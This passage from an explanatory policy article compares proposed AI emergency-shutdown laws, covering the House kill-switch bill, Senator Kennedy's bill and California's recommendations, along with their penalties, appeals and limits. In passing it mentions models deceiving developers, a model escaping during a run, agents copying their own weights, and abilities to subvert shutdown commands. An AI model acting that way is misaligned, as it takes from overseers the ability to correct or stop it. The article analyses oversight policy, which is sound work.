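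The dates may help explain the gap. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the bill the day after Sam Altman acknowledged the breach. But the draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by more than a week, so whoever wrote the exemption was probably not thinking of that case.

Congress could copy a narrower exemption from California's SB 53. Under that law, it can be a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. A model that unexpectedly deceived its developer during a hacking test could therefore trigger a report, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Congress could also exempt testing only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

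### Orders, appeals and penalties

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, Homeland Security would have to require covered companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. It would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one function, or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

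The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of the four actions through the Director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would check that it had, and send Congress a report explaining why the department acted.

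The sponsors describe this power more broadly than the draft does. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the draft, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred" before issuing an emergency order. Evidence of a credible risk could justify a requirement to be ready for milder measures, but not an emergency order.

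A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day and could not sustain the maximum fine. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still keep most of its revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more to the larger company than the fine.

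### Senator Kennedy's alternative

Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler duty in September. His AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy wanted to balance innovation with public safety and warned that a model able to improve itself might escape human control.

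On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on its merits. Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools for checking prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

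Paul's objection is weaker against the House bill because its cost and revenue tests would exclude most medical software. Leaving the switch with companies also avoids the risk of officials misusing it. But Kennedy's bill would help only where a company wants to stop a model and lacks the means, not where it could stop the model but doesn't want to lose the revenue.

Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many new AI bills. President Trump could veto them. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that he promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost,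 but she thinks he may have to reconsider on AI because concern about it is bipartisan.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom returned to the idea of a mandatory shutdown switch. On September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI and emergency shutdown. It sped up work on two new state laws about auditing AI and called for expert recommendations by November 16. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), a statement from his office, named four advisers and listed proposals under consideration, including placing independent checkers inside AI companies.

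California published recommendations on AI safety on November 18. Under them, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for AI developers and require independent testing during training, before release and afterwards. Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

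The shutdown power is meant as a last resort. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. This is better than only requiring a switch to exist, because a switch can fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September.

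Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and reports of imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. The state would license auditors and could assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about whether the company will rehire them.

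None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) also reports that Newsom wants Congress to adopt the framework or at least treat it as a minimum.

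### Can an official act in time?

Officials will almost never be the first to know that a model is misbehaving. Under a 15-day reporting rule, they might not have heard about OpenAI's September 20 escape until October. Even a 48-hour deadline is far too long to catch an agent that is copying its own weights or attacking a hospital.

So an official's order can't replace the company's own ability to shut a model down. An order is more useful against a lasting danger, such as a released model that people keep using for attacks while its developer insists the problem is minor. California's plan suits such cases because the state would step in only after the company had refused to act. Officials would still need technical advisers who already knew the model, since a department that started learning how it works during the emergency would mostly depend on the company's account.

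Bill Gates thinks lawmakers should require monitoring rather than focus on shutdown. Giella quotes him saying that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down. The September incident partly supports him, because people ended the run by hand. But it also shows that good monitoring isn't enough when stopping the run is slow. The law could reasonably require both monitoring and a fast way to stop a model. Monitoring should probably have the earlier deadline, because people have to notice an incident before they can order a stop.

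### Could a government misuse the power?

Officials might misuse a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike, help a competitor, or silence a model whose political answers they oppose. The danger is real, given that in June the federal government forced Anthropic's newest models offline without publishing its evidence. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switches, what they would turn off, and what would justify using them.

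The House bill handles the first two questions fairly well but the third less well, because its definition of lost control is so broad. Large models often do things their developers didn't intend, and a hostile official could probably find an example in any week's records. Having to explain the order to Congress would discourage flimsy excuses, and a court could eventually overturn the order. But a company could lose a week waiting for the Secretary to reconsider, and possibly much longer in court.

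The events of June also support passing a law, because officials could already use export controls to take models offline without the appeal process or report to Congress in the House bill. A statute with clear limits would be safer, but the House bill doesn't stop officials from using export controls instead. To protect companies properly, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one allowed in this kind of emergency. It could also make each order expire after, for example, 14 days unless a judge extended it.

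### Models abroad and published weights

A shutdown order works only if the government can enforce it against the developer. An American official can order OpenAI to stop a model wherever it runs, because OpenAI is an American company. A Chinese company with no American business could ignore the same order, though the US government might be able to block its service in the United States. The EU can remove a foreign model from the European market but can't make the developer stop running it elsewhere.

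The House bill may not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it applies to models offered through an API, a hosted service or something similar. If the company also runs the model for customers, officials could shut down that service, but other people's copies would keep working. Kennedy wants any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Buyers could delete the switch from a downloaded model, so it would hardly meet that requirement. Strictly applied, his rule could prevent companies from selling downloadable models at all.

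Shutdown laws could still be of some use. The most capable models are mostly hosted models from a few large American companies, so an order could reach the models likely to be the first with a new dangerous ability. Officials could then help hospitals, banks and others prepare before downloadable models caught up.

### Does any measure tie an order to test results?

No law or bill in the table specifies an evaluation score at which an official must stop a model. The EU comes closest, since the Commission can evaluate a model and demand safeguards based on what it finds, but officials decide what counts as a serious concern and whether to withdraw the model.

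SB 53 can make a company's own threshold binding, but a company that ignores it faces a penalty, and the model can stay in use. The House bill would let officials order a shutdown, but only after something happened outside testing, even if a test had already shown that the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Some more ambitious proposals would restrict models based on their capabilities. Senator Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running. The ban would depend heavily on the quality of tests for these abilities. A proposed California ballot initiative, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office has reviewed, would let a commission set criteria for increases in AI capability and, in limited circumstances,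 delay them. This is more like a staged release than a kill switch because officials would act before the next increase in capability.

California's recommendations contain most of what a rule based on test results would need: independent testing at every stage, state standards and a power to stop a model. The next bill could combine these by, for instance, requiring a developer to wait before widening access if a licensed auditor found that the model had crossed a state threshold and its safeguards had failed. An official would still have to decide whether to order an emergency shutdown.

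Lawmakers would be unwise to write a specific test score into a statute, because a test can become too easy within months and a legislature may take years to replace it. They could instead set the procedure in law and have a regulator update the tests and publish the thresholds, so that companies know in advance what result would stop a release.
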